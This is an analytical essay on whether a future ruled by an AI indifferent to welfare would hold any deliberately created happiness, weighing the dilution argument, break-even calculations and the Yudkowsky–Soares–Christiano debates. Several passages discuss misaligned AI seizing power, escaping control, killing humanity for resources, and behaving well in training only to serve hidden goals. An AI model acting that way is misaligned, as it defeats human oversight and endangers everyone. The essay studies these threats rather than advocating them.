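# Whether futures controlled by AI indifferent to welfare would contain any deliberately optimized value

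## The dilution argument and the case of an indifferent ruler

To estimate how good or bad the very long-term future will be, people often count welfare, which is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. Theories differ on whether welfare consists in experience, satisfied desires or other goods. *Byproduct welfare* is happiness or suffering that arises as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Caged hens suffer, for example, but farmers do not cage them in order to make them suffer. An agent can also produce welfare deliberately. When it does so as efficiently as it can, the result is *optimized value* if the welfare is good and *optimized disvalue* if it is bad.

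According to the *dilution argument*, byproduct welfare will hardly count in the long run. A civilization with advanced technology could build minds for the sole purpose of being happy (or miserable), and those minds would have far more welfare per unit of matter and energy than minds built to do anything else. A small quantity of them would outweigh all the welfare produced as a side effect of other activities. The argument only works if somebody with resources wants such minds to exist, and it is unclear how much of it still applies if nearly all the resources belong to an AI that is indifferent to welfare.

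### An AI in control of the future

Here, an AI controls the long-term future if its goals determine how nearly all available resources are used and no one can later overturn the result. Those resources could span many galaxies if a civilization spreads outward from Earth. All the matter and energy such a civilization could eventually reach and use is usually called the *cosmic endowment*.

An AI could want the endowment without having unusual goals. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, points out that any agent that cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever it wants the resources for. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people would begin in much the same way as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*,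 think it likely that an AI that escaped human control and ended humanity would colonize space, and that it might create many digital minds along the way because they were useful.

Surviving humans, rival AIs or alien civilizations might keep some of the endowment, and their share could matter a great deal to the dispute. The simplest case, and the hardest for the dilution argument, is a single AI that controls the whole endowment.

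Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future agents' preferences with those we would have after long and careful reflection. Preferences are *parallel* to ours if they agree with ours, *anti-parallel* if they favor what we think is bad, and *orthogonal* if they concern things we are neutral about. An AI's goals might have nothing to do with welfare because the space of possible preferences is vast. If its preferences develop independently of ours, they are much more likely to be about something else altogether than to be the exact reverse. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz remark that it has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as people have no particular aversion to paperclips.

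The counting step in this reasoning can be challenged because it treats an AI's goals as something like a random draw from all possible goals, when developers train their systems on human writing and human judgments. If some of the concern for welfare in that material survives training, an uncontrolled AI might end up with goals that are mostly orthogonal and slightly parallel. However, Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that an AI which humans control at first may not stay under control, because keeping its goals fixed while it learns and improves itself might hold it back, especially if it has competitors.

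Orthogonal preferences can still lead to harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of conservationists and people who worry about wild animal suffering. Conservationists do not want animals to suffer, and the other group does not object to ecosystems as such, but the two will often disagree about whether to preserve a habitat. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not be opposed to people as such, but it would conflict with anyone using metal that could become paperclips.

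### Strict and near indifference

A *welfare-indifferent AI* is one whose goals give no weight, or almost no weight, to anyone's welfare. It is *strictly indifferent* if the weight is exactly zero and *nearly indifferent* if the weight is tiny but positive. People don't usually make this distinction, and would call a landlord indifferent if he would spend a penny, but no more, to spare a tenant a year of misery. But with the cosmic endowment at stake, even a tiny weight on welfare may determine whether the future contains any deliberately optimized value, so two writers who both call a future AI "indifferent" may have quite different futures in mind.

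Brauner and Grosse-Holz come close to this distinction, though not in these terms, when they write that "a little concern for the welfare of sentient tools could go a long way". *Sentient tools* are minds made to do a job, such as robots, software workers or simulated people, that can also feel. An AI with a trace of concern might design its tools to suffer less while they work, which would change the side effects of its activity. It might also set aside some resources to make happy minds for their own sake, which would add deliberately optimized value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly mean the first, and they add a condition. If suffering were very important for doing the task well, tools that fare well could require far more resources than tools that fare badly, and a little concern might not be enough to make the AI choose them. They expect that most suffering could be removed without much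 loss of output.

The resources an AI spends on a goal also need not match the weight it gives that goal. A nearly indifferent AI may spend nothing on welfare if its other goals always offer a better return on the next unit of resources. How likely this is depends on whether its goals have *linear returns*, so that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to the AI as the last, or *diminishing returns*, so that each extra unit is worth less. Conversely, a strictly indifferent AI may spend something on welfare if doing so gets it something it wants. For example, a human faction with bargaining power could ask for such spending as part of a settlement. Some writers think that even agents far out of reach could obtain it through *acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot communicate or affect each other cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other does.

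### How the dilution argument works

The fullest version of the argument is in part 1.2 of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article, which asks whether reducing the risk of human extinction makes the long-term future better in expectation. They assume that welfare is what matters, that it adds up across beings, and that creating a being with good welfare is good and creating one with bad welfare is bad. Someone who rejects the last assumption, or who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, will find what follows less useful.

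The dilution argument starts from the premise that tools have grown steadily more powerful and will continue to. Future agents will therefore be able to shape the world to their preferences to a degree nobody can today, and what they want will matter more and more relative to what nature happens to supply.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then divide future beings into powerful agents and powerless beings. The agents look after themselves reasonably well because they have the means and benefit from cooperating. The powerless beings are mostly sentient tools. They could include farmed animals, or insects released to make other planets habitable, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on digital minds that run machines, serve as subjects in simulated experiments or populate entertainments. If digital minds can feel, agents could make enormous numbers of them, and tools would outnumber agents many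 times over. If the agents were indifferent to the tools' welfare, that welfare would depend entirely on side effects, and it is unclear whether those would be good or bad on balance.

On this picture alone, the welfare of the future would be mainly byproduct welfare, as it arguably is today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list factory farming as a case in which harmful side effects outweigh the intended benefits. Their conclusion reverses when they consider minds that agents create in order to affect welfare. An altruist might simulate many minds in bliss, while a sadist, or someone carrying out a threat, might simulate minds in agony. Such minds would hold much more welfare, good or bad, per unit of resources than minds made as tools, because their makers select them for nothing else. Someone designing happy minds would choose the number of minds and the intensity of feeling that produce the most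 happiness, whereas someone designing tools would choose whatever number and feelings get the job done with the fewest resources.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, that only a fraction of that goes to conscious experience, and that only a fraction of the experience is near a peak. They conclude that purpose-built minds might be "orders of magnitude more efficient", and that these minds, rather than side effects on tools, would mainly determine how good or bad the future is. Resources arranged this way are called *hedonium*. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, uses the term alongside "dolorium", its counterpart for pain.

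Christiano had reached a similar position five years earlier by comparing altruists with self-interested people. He suspected that people acting on altruistic preferences would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, and an empty universe contains no happiness. They also have no particular reason to make each new generation the sort of people who enjoy their lives. Christiano describes two possible futures that self-interest would not lead the inhabitants to change. In one, nearly all resources support automation that experiences nothing, and the other is full of minds that crave survival but take no joy in it.

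*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of a series by the research organisation Forethought on improving the long-term future, makes the point more generally. Suppose Alice wants to own as many books as possible for their own sake, while Bob wants books because he finds it useful to be well-read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she never reads. Similarly, an agent that makes happy minds only when they are useful will make fewer of them than an agent that wants them to exist. An orthogonal AI is at best in Bob's position, and may be in a worse one, since the most useful minds might feel nothing or feel bad.

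### The exception for orthogonal preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge a limit to their argument: future agents' preferences may be orthogonal to concern for welfare, in which case "little (dis-)value optimized sentience will be produced". They mention this only briefly because they expect more of the preferences that shape the future to be parallel to such concern than anti-parallel, which is enough for their purposes. They consider the whole range of futures that might follow if humanity survives for now, many of which contain at least some people or post-humans who care about welfare.

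Their summary shows how much the argument depends on there being many agents. They write that even if *most* future agents were completely indifferent to sentient tools, the intended creation of happy minds could plausibly outweigh the side effects. In a civilization of many agents, the minority who are not indifferent have resources of their own. If a single AI controls everything, there is no such minority in its domain, so resources go to welfare only if that AI spends them on it, for whatever reason.

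Christiano's version has the same problem at an earlier step. He expected altruists to have influence in the long run because he thought selection favours patience. Agents who care about what happens in a thousand years will save, plan and invest for it, and agents who care only about themselves in the near term will not. But a paperclip maximizer is also patient. Christiano himself says that if anyone builds systems that expand because expansion serves their goals, selection should not favour some of those goals over others. Patience therefore gives altruists an advantage over short-sighted egoists but not over an orthogonal AI. In a reply to a commenter, he granted that human values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website,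 disputes all three premises it attributes to Christiano, which are that people who care about the long term will have outsized influence, that they will share his values, and that if both hold, the future will be good by his standards. The paper ends in deep uncertainty.

If the exception applies, the byproducts make up all of the future's value and disvalue, and they scale with the size of the endowment. This is one way an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, could arise. An s-risk is *incidental* if the suffering is a byproduct and *agential* if someone intends it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that some of the most discussed s-risks are incidental, and they think most of the future's expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. The dilution argument is therefore weakest for indifferent rulers, one of the cases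 where people would most want reassurance.

### The balance per unit of resources

A short sum makes it possible to say how much deliberate spending the argument needs. Let the ruling agent spend a share f of its resources on producing optimized value and a share g on producing optimized disvalue. Each unit of resources yields e units of welfare in the first use and d units of harm in the second. A further share s runs sentient tools, and w is their average welfare per unit of resources, positive if they fare well on the whole and negative if they fare badly. Whatever remains goes into things that feel nothing, paperclips for instance, and adds nothing. The balance of welfare per unit of resources is then:

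f·e − g·d + s·w

The first two terms are deliberate and the third is a byproduct. The size of the cosmic endowment multiplies all three equally, so a larger endowment increases the total without changing which term is largest.

Now set g to zero, leaving aside the possibility that some of the deliberate spending goes into harm. Optimized welfare is then equal in size to byproduct welfare when f·e = s·|w|, where |w| is the size of w regardless of its sign. Dividing both sides by e gives the *break-even share*, the fraction of resources spent deliberately on welfare at which the two are equal:

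f* = s·|w| / e

At any other share, the ratio of optimized to byproduct welfare is f divided by f*. If the tools suffer on balance, the total also changes from negative to positive at f*. If they fare well, f* is only the share at which half of the welfare is deliberate.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI uses 1% of its resources to run sentient tools (s = 0.01), that the tools' average welfare has a size of 1 per unit of resources, and that optimized minds have a million times as much (e = 1,000,000). The break-even share of resources for optimized minds is then 0.01 divided by 1,000,000, or one hundred-millionth. If the AI uses one billionth of its resources for these minds, it produces a tenth as much welfare deliberately as it does by accident. If it uses one thousandth, it produces 100,000 times as much deliberately, and the tools' welfare barely affects the total.

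If the share f is exactly zero, the size of e makes no difference and only s·w is left. The distinction between strict and near indifference matters so much because the dilution argument does not apply at zero, yet the outcome is extremely sensitive to f just above it.

How much the example depends on its inputs is worth checking, since nobody has measured any of them. The figure of a million for e is an assumption, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim only "orders of magnitude". Their remarks about the brain allow a rough and lower alternative. If a tenth of the brain's energy goes to conscious experience, and a tenth of that experience is near its peak (both tenths are guesses made for the sake of the sum), then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives one part in 500, and a mind that was all peak experience would be 500 times as efficient as a human body. The true ratio could be higher, because a designer would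 not have to stop at human peaks. It could also be lower, because a digital tool has no digestion or muscles to support and so wastes less than a human body does. With |w| kept at 1, the break-even share comes out as follows:

| Share that runs sentient tools (s) | e = 500 | e = 10,000 | e = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
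| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Across this range, the required share never exceeds a tenth of one percent, so the dilution argument holds up well under quite different assumptions for an agent with even a modest interest in welfare. For an agent whose interest is minute, the result depends on the assumptions. A share of one in a million is far more than enough in the top right corner of the table and far too little in the bottom left.

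The break-even share can also depend on the reader's ethics. Someone who expects the tools to suffer, and who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness, needs a share ten times as large for the two to balance. If some of the tools suffer severely, there is no break-even share for someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering.

A more basic doubt is whether e measures anything. Simon Knutsson argues that people who speak of sums of pleasure minus pain, or of units of pleasure per joule of energy, should explain much more carefully what they mean. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a being can notice, so that a being with more such steps between misery and bliss can have more pleasure or pain. An engineer who set out to maximize that count might build something with an enormous number of steps, but Knutsson suspects that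 we might not recognise it as feeling more pleasure or pain than a human does. If this is right, a very high value of e may partly reflect the choice of measure. The dilution argument could survive a fairly large correction of this kind, as the table indicates, but it still requires the purpose-built mind to be much better off in some sense.

Optimized value can also outweigh the byproducts in a future that is nearly worthless compared with what it might have been. In the example, an AI that spends one thousandth of its resources on happy minds produces an average of 1,000 units of welfare per unit of resources, when 1,000,000 was possible. That far outweighs the byproducts, but 99.9% of the achievable value is lost. *Convergence and Compromise* is mostly about that larger loss. Forethought asks what it would take to reach a "mostly-great" future, one that captures most of the achievable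 value, and judges this unlikely if no one is aiming at the good. A future needs much less deliberate value to outweigh an indifferent AI's side effects than to be mostly great.

### One future and the average over many

The statement that optimized value would outweigh byproducts can mean two things. It can mean that in a given future, with a particular AI in charge, someone spends more than the break-even share on welfare. It can also mean that optimized value dominates in expectation, which is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. For someone who does not know what kind of AI will end up in control, the second claim may be true even if the great majority of futures contain no optimized value.

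The earlier illustrative numbers gave a break-even share of one hundred-millionth. If there is a 99% chance that the ruling AI spends nothing on welfare and a 1% chance that it spends one thousandth of its resources, the expected share is 1% of one thousandth, or one part in 100,000. That is a thousand times the break-even share, so optimized value outweighs the byproducts by a factor of a thousand in expectation, even though there is a 99% chance that the byproducts are all there is.

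In a civilization of a hundred agents with equal resources, where 99 spend nothing on welfare and one spends a thousandth of what it has, the share spent on welfare is again one part in 100,000. But here that is the actual share, not an expected value, and the happy minds certainly exist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's phrase about most agents being indifferent fits this case. With a single ruler, a 1% chance of concern reflects our uncertainty, and only one of the possibilities will come true.

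A comment thread under *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a post that gives reasons for optimism about suffering in the long run, shows how easily people confuse the probability of a good future with the future's expected value. One commenter thought it very likely that Earth's descendants would end up with values alien to ours. He noted that such a civilization might contain little happiness or suffering if consciousness turned out not to be useful for much, though he believed it was useful. The post's author replied that any positive probability of a future with recognisably human values ought to make the expected value positive. The commenter explained that he had meant the probability of a good future. With perhaps an 80% chance of an alien future, and even odds on whether an alien future is good or bad on balance, there was at least a 40% chance of a bad one. He accepted that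 the expected value might well be positive by the values of many people on the forum.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz explicitly make a claim of the second type. They believe that the rather good futures, in which agents spend many resources on things we value, contain more net value than the rather bad ones contain net disvalue. Their optimism therefore doesn't depend on most futures being good. In the bad futures, agents are largely selfish or have orthogonal goals, and hardly anyone optimizes for harm, so the total is closer to zero. This applies the dilution argument across possible futures, where it can succeed even if it gives no reason to think an orthogonal future would be good for its inhabitants.

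Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines value in terms of gambles, so its measure already includes weighting by probability. On its definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Calling one future a thousand times better than another therefore means that a one-in-a-thousand chance of the first, with near-term extinction otherwise, is as good as getting the second for certain. On this measure, a 1% possibility can outweigh the other 99%, though that may seem suspicious.

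The inputs are the doubtful part of the argument. In the example, anyone who believes that byproducts dominate in expectation must put the chance of a one-thousandth share below one in 100,000, which is more confidence than most people could justify about the goals of a machine that does not yet exist. But this threshold is as uncertain as e. If e is 500, the brain-based figure, instead of a million, the break-even share rises to one in 50,000. A 1% chance of a one-thousandth share would then be worth only half as much in expectation as the byproducts, and the chance would have to reach 2% for the two to be equal.

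## The view that there would be none

Some writers on AI risk believe that if an AI with goals unrelated to welfare took over, the cosmic endowment would contain almost nothing good. They think that good things exist in quantity only when somebody sets out to make them, and that under such an AI, nobody with the resources to do this would try.

### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known case for this view. He argues that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". Joe Carlsmith quotes and examines this claim in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

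Yudkowsky begins by observing that human values have many components, several of which are necessary. He imagines minds that have every component but one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that placed no value on experience might make genuine discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this is possible. He thinks each of these omissions would remove nearly all the value from the future.

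The omissions matter so much because the AI would optimize very hard. Carlsmith reconstructs this step using "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Two goals can lead to the same choices among familiar options but very different choices at the extremes. If an AI searches an enormous space of possibilities for whatever scores highest on a slightly wrong goal, a high score may no longer be evidence of value. We should then expect the result to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter.

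Yudkowsky doubts that a very intelligent AI would find the missing component by itself, even if that component were boredom. Any agent looking for the best option has a reason to try new things, but he thinks most agents that maximize a fixed goal would explore only as long as it helped them achieve that goal, and then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way we evolved. The AI would not correct its goal either, because it would judge any correction by the goal it already had. If no agent wanted a worthwhile universe, nothing would produce one or restore the desire for one.

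Most of this argument is unnecessary if the AI is indifferent to welfare. The disputed steps concern near misses, in which an AI has almost the right values. Carlsmith says the extremal Goodhart argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the two goals diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of slight difference. But an AI that wants only paperclips is not a near miss, so these objections give little reason to expect deliberate value from it. The view that there would be none needs only the last step, that nobody makes valuable things without wanting them.

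Yudkowsky's examples also depend on a notion of worth broader than welfare. A universe that replays one blissful experience forever is close to what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call optimized value. Carlsmith has friends who endorse futures like that, or who would accept pleasant lives without contact with reality. Of the three omissions, only the loss of experience would eliminate welfare, and then only if welfare consists in experience.

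### Concern for others is not free

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) expects a bleak future because he doubts that AIs would care about anyone having fun, including minds quite unlike ours. People who want the future to reflect human values are often accused of being parochial, but Soares would count it as a win if the future were full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand.

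Soares argues that broad concern for others is one particular thing a mind can want. Humans can think fondly of an ant queen and hope she gets what she desires, but this does not make her think fondly of us. He suspects his critics think he is asking for an AI that shares his personal preferences, such as his taste in ice cream, while they assume that any AI will automatically come to want everyone to flourish. That wish feels universal to the people who have it because it is about everyone, but something still has to cause a mind to have it. One commenter adds that an AI could understand such a wish perfectly without sharing it.

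Another commenter hopes that any AI able to reflect on these questions would end up trying to maximize positive experience because, without other goals, nothing else seems worth striving for. This argument offers little reassurance about an indifferent AI, which does have another goal. A more serious suggestion is that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved in groups where helping others benefited the helper, and that training AIs together under similar incentives might have the same effect. Soares could accept this, since it describes something people could deliberately do to make AIs cosmopolitan.

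Soares's claim is therefore weaker than the view that there would be no deliberately optimized value. When a reader suspected that he was going to argue further that such values are hard to instil, Soares replied that the reader had misunderstood him. The conclusion that nobody in charge will care also depends on two other beliefs: that developers will not do what it takes to instil such values, and that training will not make AIs even slightly kind. Christiano disputes the second.

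### Minds that are conscious by accident

In a 2018 comment thread about which AIs would be good successors to humanity, one participant proposed working out how much experience different futures would contain, and how good or bad it would be. Christiano replied that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experience. If an AI wanted there to be many Xs, and Xs happened to have valuable experiences, he thought we would probably still not get a morally relevant amount of valuable experience, "because no one is optimizing for it".

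This applies the dilution argument to accidental value. Xs would fall short of purpose-built minds just as sentient tools do. At the earlier illustrative ratio of a million to one, an AI that turned the entire endowment into Xs with ordinary welfare would achieve one millionth of the possible value. With the lower, brain-based figure of 500, it would achieve a five-hundredth. To do much better, the features the AI liked in an X would have to be the same features that make a mind happy, and nothing would be pushing them to coincide.

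However, the amount is negligible only by comparison with purpose-built minds, which don't exist in the indifferent AI's future. If the Xs filled the endowment, they would have a hundred times as much welfare as tools of the same kind that used 1% of it, and they would largely determine how good or bad the future was. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to give up the endowment in the hope of lucky side effects, but it doesn't show that such a future would be no better or worse than an empty universe.

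Christiano also restricted the argument to AIs whose success we would not welcome for its own sake. He thought some unaligned AIs might be good successors, such as a simulated civilization that evolves inside a computer and is then allowed to take over. The other participant objected that there might be no ruling agent at all. Artificial life with messy and inconsistent preferences could still have valuable experiences, and competition could determine the future more than anyone's plan does. In that case, nobody would be optimizing for welfare or single-mindedly for paperclips.

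### Hanson's dissent

The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that he had read all the posts behind it and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed that the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or that good values only became unlikely at the stage after ours. Both answers are somewhat awkward. If an unguided process produced values worth having in the only known case, such values may not be so rare. The view that they become rare only after us requires an explanation of what changes.

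Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. This explains the apparent luck, since creatures with quite different values would be just as pleased with their own history, but it does not show how many other processes would lead to values that *we* would be pleased with. The best answer to Hanson's second question is probably that a designer can give an AI a goal, such as making paperclips, that evolution would hardly ever produce. Some commenters drew this contrast between evolved and designed minds, but whether training a modern AI is more like evolution or more like writing down a goal is a separate question.

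Hanson also disagrees about what we should want. Carlsmith describes him as uneasy that people worried about AI seek so much control over future values, given that our human descendants would probably drift far from our values too. A commenter under Soares's post summarizes Hanson as expecting any descendants who spread to the stars to do complex and valuable things. According to another summary in the same discussion, of a position attributed to Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton, the paperclip example is persuasive because of an unrealistic assumption that AIs would create something sterile.

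If this is right, an AI's future could be much more interesting than Yudkowsky expects, but it might still contain no welfare. A machine civilization could dismantle planets, master fusion and invent new mathematics without its members feeling anything. On theories that tie welfare to experience, Hanson must also claim that complex activity brings minds that feel, and that they feel good on balance. Even then, their welfare would be a byproduct unless someone in that civilization cared about it.

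### No value, or less than the best

In *Better Futures* (2025), the Forethought series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a conclusion that sounds much like Yudkowsky's. They argue that futures which achieve most of the possible value are a narrow target, and that a society which hit it would almost certainly have been aiming at it. They consider a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives and there is very little suffering. Even this future could fall far short. For example, it might be too small, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a civilization that stays in one solar system.

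They suggest that value may be a product of several factors, so that a low value for one makes the whole product low. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average product of N factors is then (1/2)^N. For five factors, the average is about 0.03, while the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48, so an average future is worth about a fifteenth of one at that percentile. In another of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is only 0.03, so the product is 0.021.

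A product of 0.021 is a severe loss, but the product would be zero only if one of the factors were, and a random draw between 0 and 1 is practically never exactly zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures which miss the target would be wonderful in absolute terms. They call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely when nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. Even on a fussy view, a future worth 1% of the best can contain an enormous amount of good.

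The introduction to *Better Futures* groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction, as a future of roughly zero value. The claim that near-best futures are a narrow target cannot justify this by itself, because it counts equally against the common-sense utopia. The low estimate for AI takeover has to rest on the AI's indifference to welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a society run by AIs could be close to the best possible if the AIs arrived at the right moral view and acted on it.

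Fragility matters more when the AI cares a little about welfare but is slightly wrong about what it is. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if we took an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created from it would fall off rapidly. To include this in the earlier calculation, let q be the fraction of the best achievable welfare per unit of resources that the AI's version of happiness delivers. The break-even share then rises from f* to f*/q. In the example where f* was one hundred-millionth, a version that delivers a thousandth of the best (q = 0.001) raises the share to one part in 100,000, which is still very small. If q is only one millionth, the minds the AI makes out of concern are no better off than its tools, the required share is a full 1%, and the dilution argument loses its force. If q is zero or negative, no share of resources is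 enough.

An AI that gives some weight to the right goal is different from one fully committed to a slightly wrong goal. A commenter under *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* suggests that, by utilitarian standards, an AI with partly utilitarian values would be "just" a few times less valuable than a fully utilitarian one, provided the utilitarian part is strong enough. This is plausible if the AI divides its resources between goals and gets the utilitarian one right. Extremal Goodhart gives no reason to expect the resources spent on that goal to become worthless because the rest go into paperclips.

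Extreme fragility is also difficult to confine to AIs. Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, are similar people, yet the first group would optimize the universe toward bliss and the second toward emptiness. If every small difference in values were fatal, most humans would be paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. He thinks many people would do far better than that, which suggests q is not always close to zero.

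### What the view has to assume

Four assumptions together lead to a future with no deliberately optimized value. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. They are probably not independent, but the chance that all four are true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one.

This view requires the AI to be strictly indifferent to welfare, or so nearly indifferent that it devotes no resources to it. Neither Yudkowsky's claim that values are fragile nor Soares's claim that concern is not free shows that an AI would give welfare exactly zero weight.

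The view assumes a single ruler, or several that are all equally indifferent. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that an AI can only pursue one goal relentlessly if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage. Otherwise, other agents may keep resources and use them for what they value. Soares limits his prediction to the region Earth-originating life could influence, which he puts at roughly a billion light-years, and hopes that distant aliens do better with their own regions.

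The view also requires that there be *no effective trade* in which the AI produces welfare in exchange for something else. A commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* suggests that an AI might store human minds and sell them to aliens a billion years later. A buyer who cared about those minds could make their welfare a condition of the sale.

Finally, the view requires that the ruling AI itself have no welfare. An AI indifferent to welfare could still have it, just as a person absorbed in mathematics may fare well without caring about welfare. A rough list in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay rates the chance that a paperclip maximizer would have something like pleasure and pain as "medium", and the chances of boredom and a sense of humor as "low". Some theories of welfare do not require feelings. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that if satisfied preferences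 are what matters, aligning AI with human goals is not clearly beneficial by total utilitarian standards, because an unaligned AI would have preferences to satisfy too. It concedes that its case becomes much weaker if alignment would make future minds more likely to be conscious.

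## The view that the AI would keep some concern from its human training data

Some writers expect that an AI that escaped control and took power would still have some concern for welfare, and would use part of the cosmic endowment to promote it. A paperclip maximizer is strictly indifferent to welfare by definition, but real AI systems get their goals from training, and companies train them largely on text by people, most of whom care at least a little about others.

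### How an AI could seize power and still care

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It has to predict the writing of both nurses and bullies, so it learns to imitate both. At this stage, the kindness of its output depends on the prompt and varies about as much as kindness does across books and websites. Developers then use character training to make it play one role consistently. People or other models rate its answers, and the training strengthens whatever produced the helpful, honest and harmless ones. Companies increasingly add training on tasks such as programming, where an automatic check scores the result without rewarding kindness.

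Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained in notes from 2025 how this could yield an AI that takes power and has partly decent aims. Developers try to teach an AI good aims as well as restraint, such as not lying, obeying the law and accepting correction. Whether it seizes power depends mainly on its restraint, because nearly any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power. Training could therefore fail to instill restraint but still give the AI fairly good aims.

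The concern might survive only in a distorted form. If raters favor answers that comfort people in distress, a model might learn to care how people feel, or it might learn to value grateful replies. Both goals lead to the same ratings in training, but an AI with the second goal might use a galaxy's resources to produce grateful messages. In the earlier calculation, such distortion lowers q, the fraction of the best achievable welfare that the AI's version of happiness delivers.

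An AI might also develop goals unrelated to what its developers intended, and behave well in training only because doing so serves those goals. People who expect this tend to think an AI in power would have no concern for welfare, while those who expect it to learn a flawed version of the intended values tend to think it would have some.

### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Christiano made the case for slight kindness in comments under Soares's essay on cosmopolitan values. He accepted the essay's narrow claim that concern for others does not arise automatically, but he objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

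He uses "kindness" to mean caring whether weak existing agents get what they want, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on such agents. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it strange to be so sure that AIs would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

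His main argument is that messy preferences with many parts probably include some kindness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each part independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. An AI with a single goal would then have a 0.1% chance of any kindness, an AI with 100 parts about a 10% chance, and an AI with 1,000 parts about a 63% chance. If those 1,000 parts have equal weight, a single kind part has a thousandth of the total, which is a billion times more than a trillionth. The argument depends heavily on the parts being independent, though. If the same training process shaped all of them, they might all lack kindness.

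Christiano adds that selection would hardly act against such a small concern, since an AI that gives up a trillionth of its resources has practically no disadvantage against one that gives up nothing. One commenter was less sure, because tiny concerns might gradually disappear if AIs build successors for many generations and the most acquisitive ones leave the most successors. But the commenter also noted that a patient AI could behave exactly like an unkind one until the competition was over, and then act on its concern.

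According to Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that human kindness has many particular causes. Early humans had to trade favors, were not clever enough to keep explicit accounts of them, usually lived near allies and used empathy to predict one another. Aliens might share enough of this history to have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, while AIs built by machine learning would have almost no chance. Christiano thinks the list supports his own view. If ten separate factors each add some kindness, other minds will have their own mix of factors, and their total kindness should vary less than if it depended on one accident. He also sees similar causes in machine learning, where developers train systems to imitate people known to be kind and to behave kindly.

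He does grant that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become clever. He agrees that if this training included enough cases where kindness was a serious liability, it would eventually remove it.

Soares focuses more on the form the concern would take. He accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on existing people's preferences "in precisely the right way", people might well have an enjoyable future. But there are many ways to satisfy a preference. An AI might grant wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares thinks humans settle such questions in one particular way and an AI would probably settle them differently.

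He even doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might satisfy the preferences of all the fish for five dollars, but not if the same money could help the fish become wiser creatures that understood friendship. An agent may decline to spend even a tiny amount of resources on satisfying others' preferences if it would rather use them for a similar purpose.

Christiano thinks Soares makes ordinary helpfulness sound harder than it is. When people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they usually try something else. Soares replied that a creature with inconsistent preferences might agree to every step and still reach an outcome it would have rejected at the start. The exchange shifted Soares a little, and he came to think the argument gave at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep people around and warp them to its taste instead of killing them.

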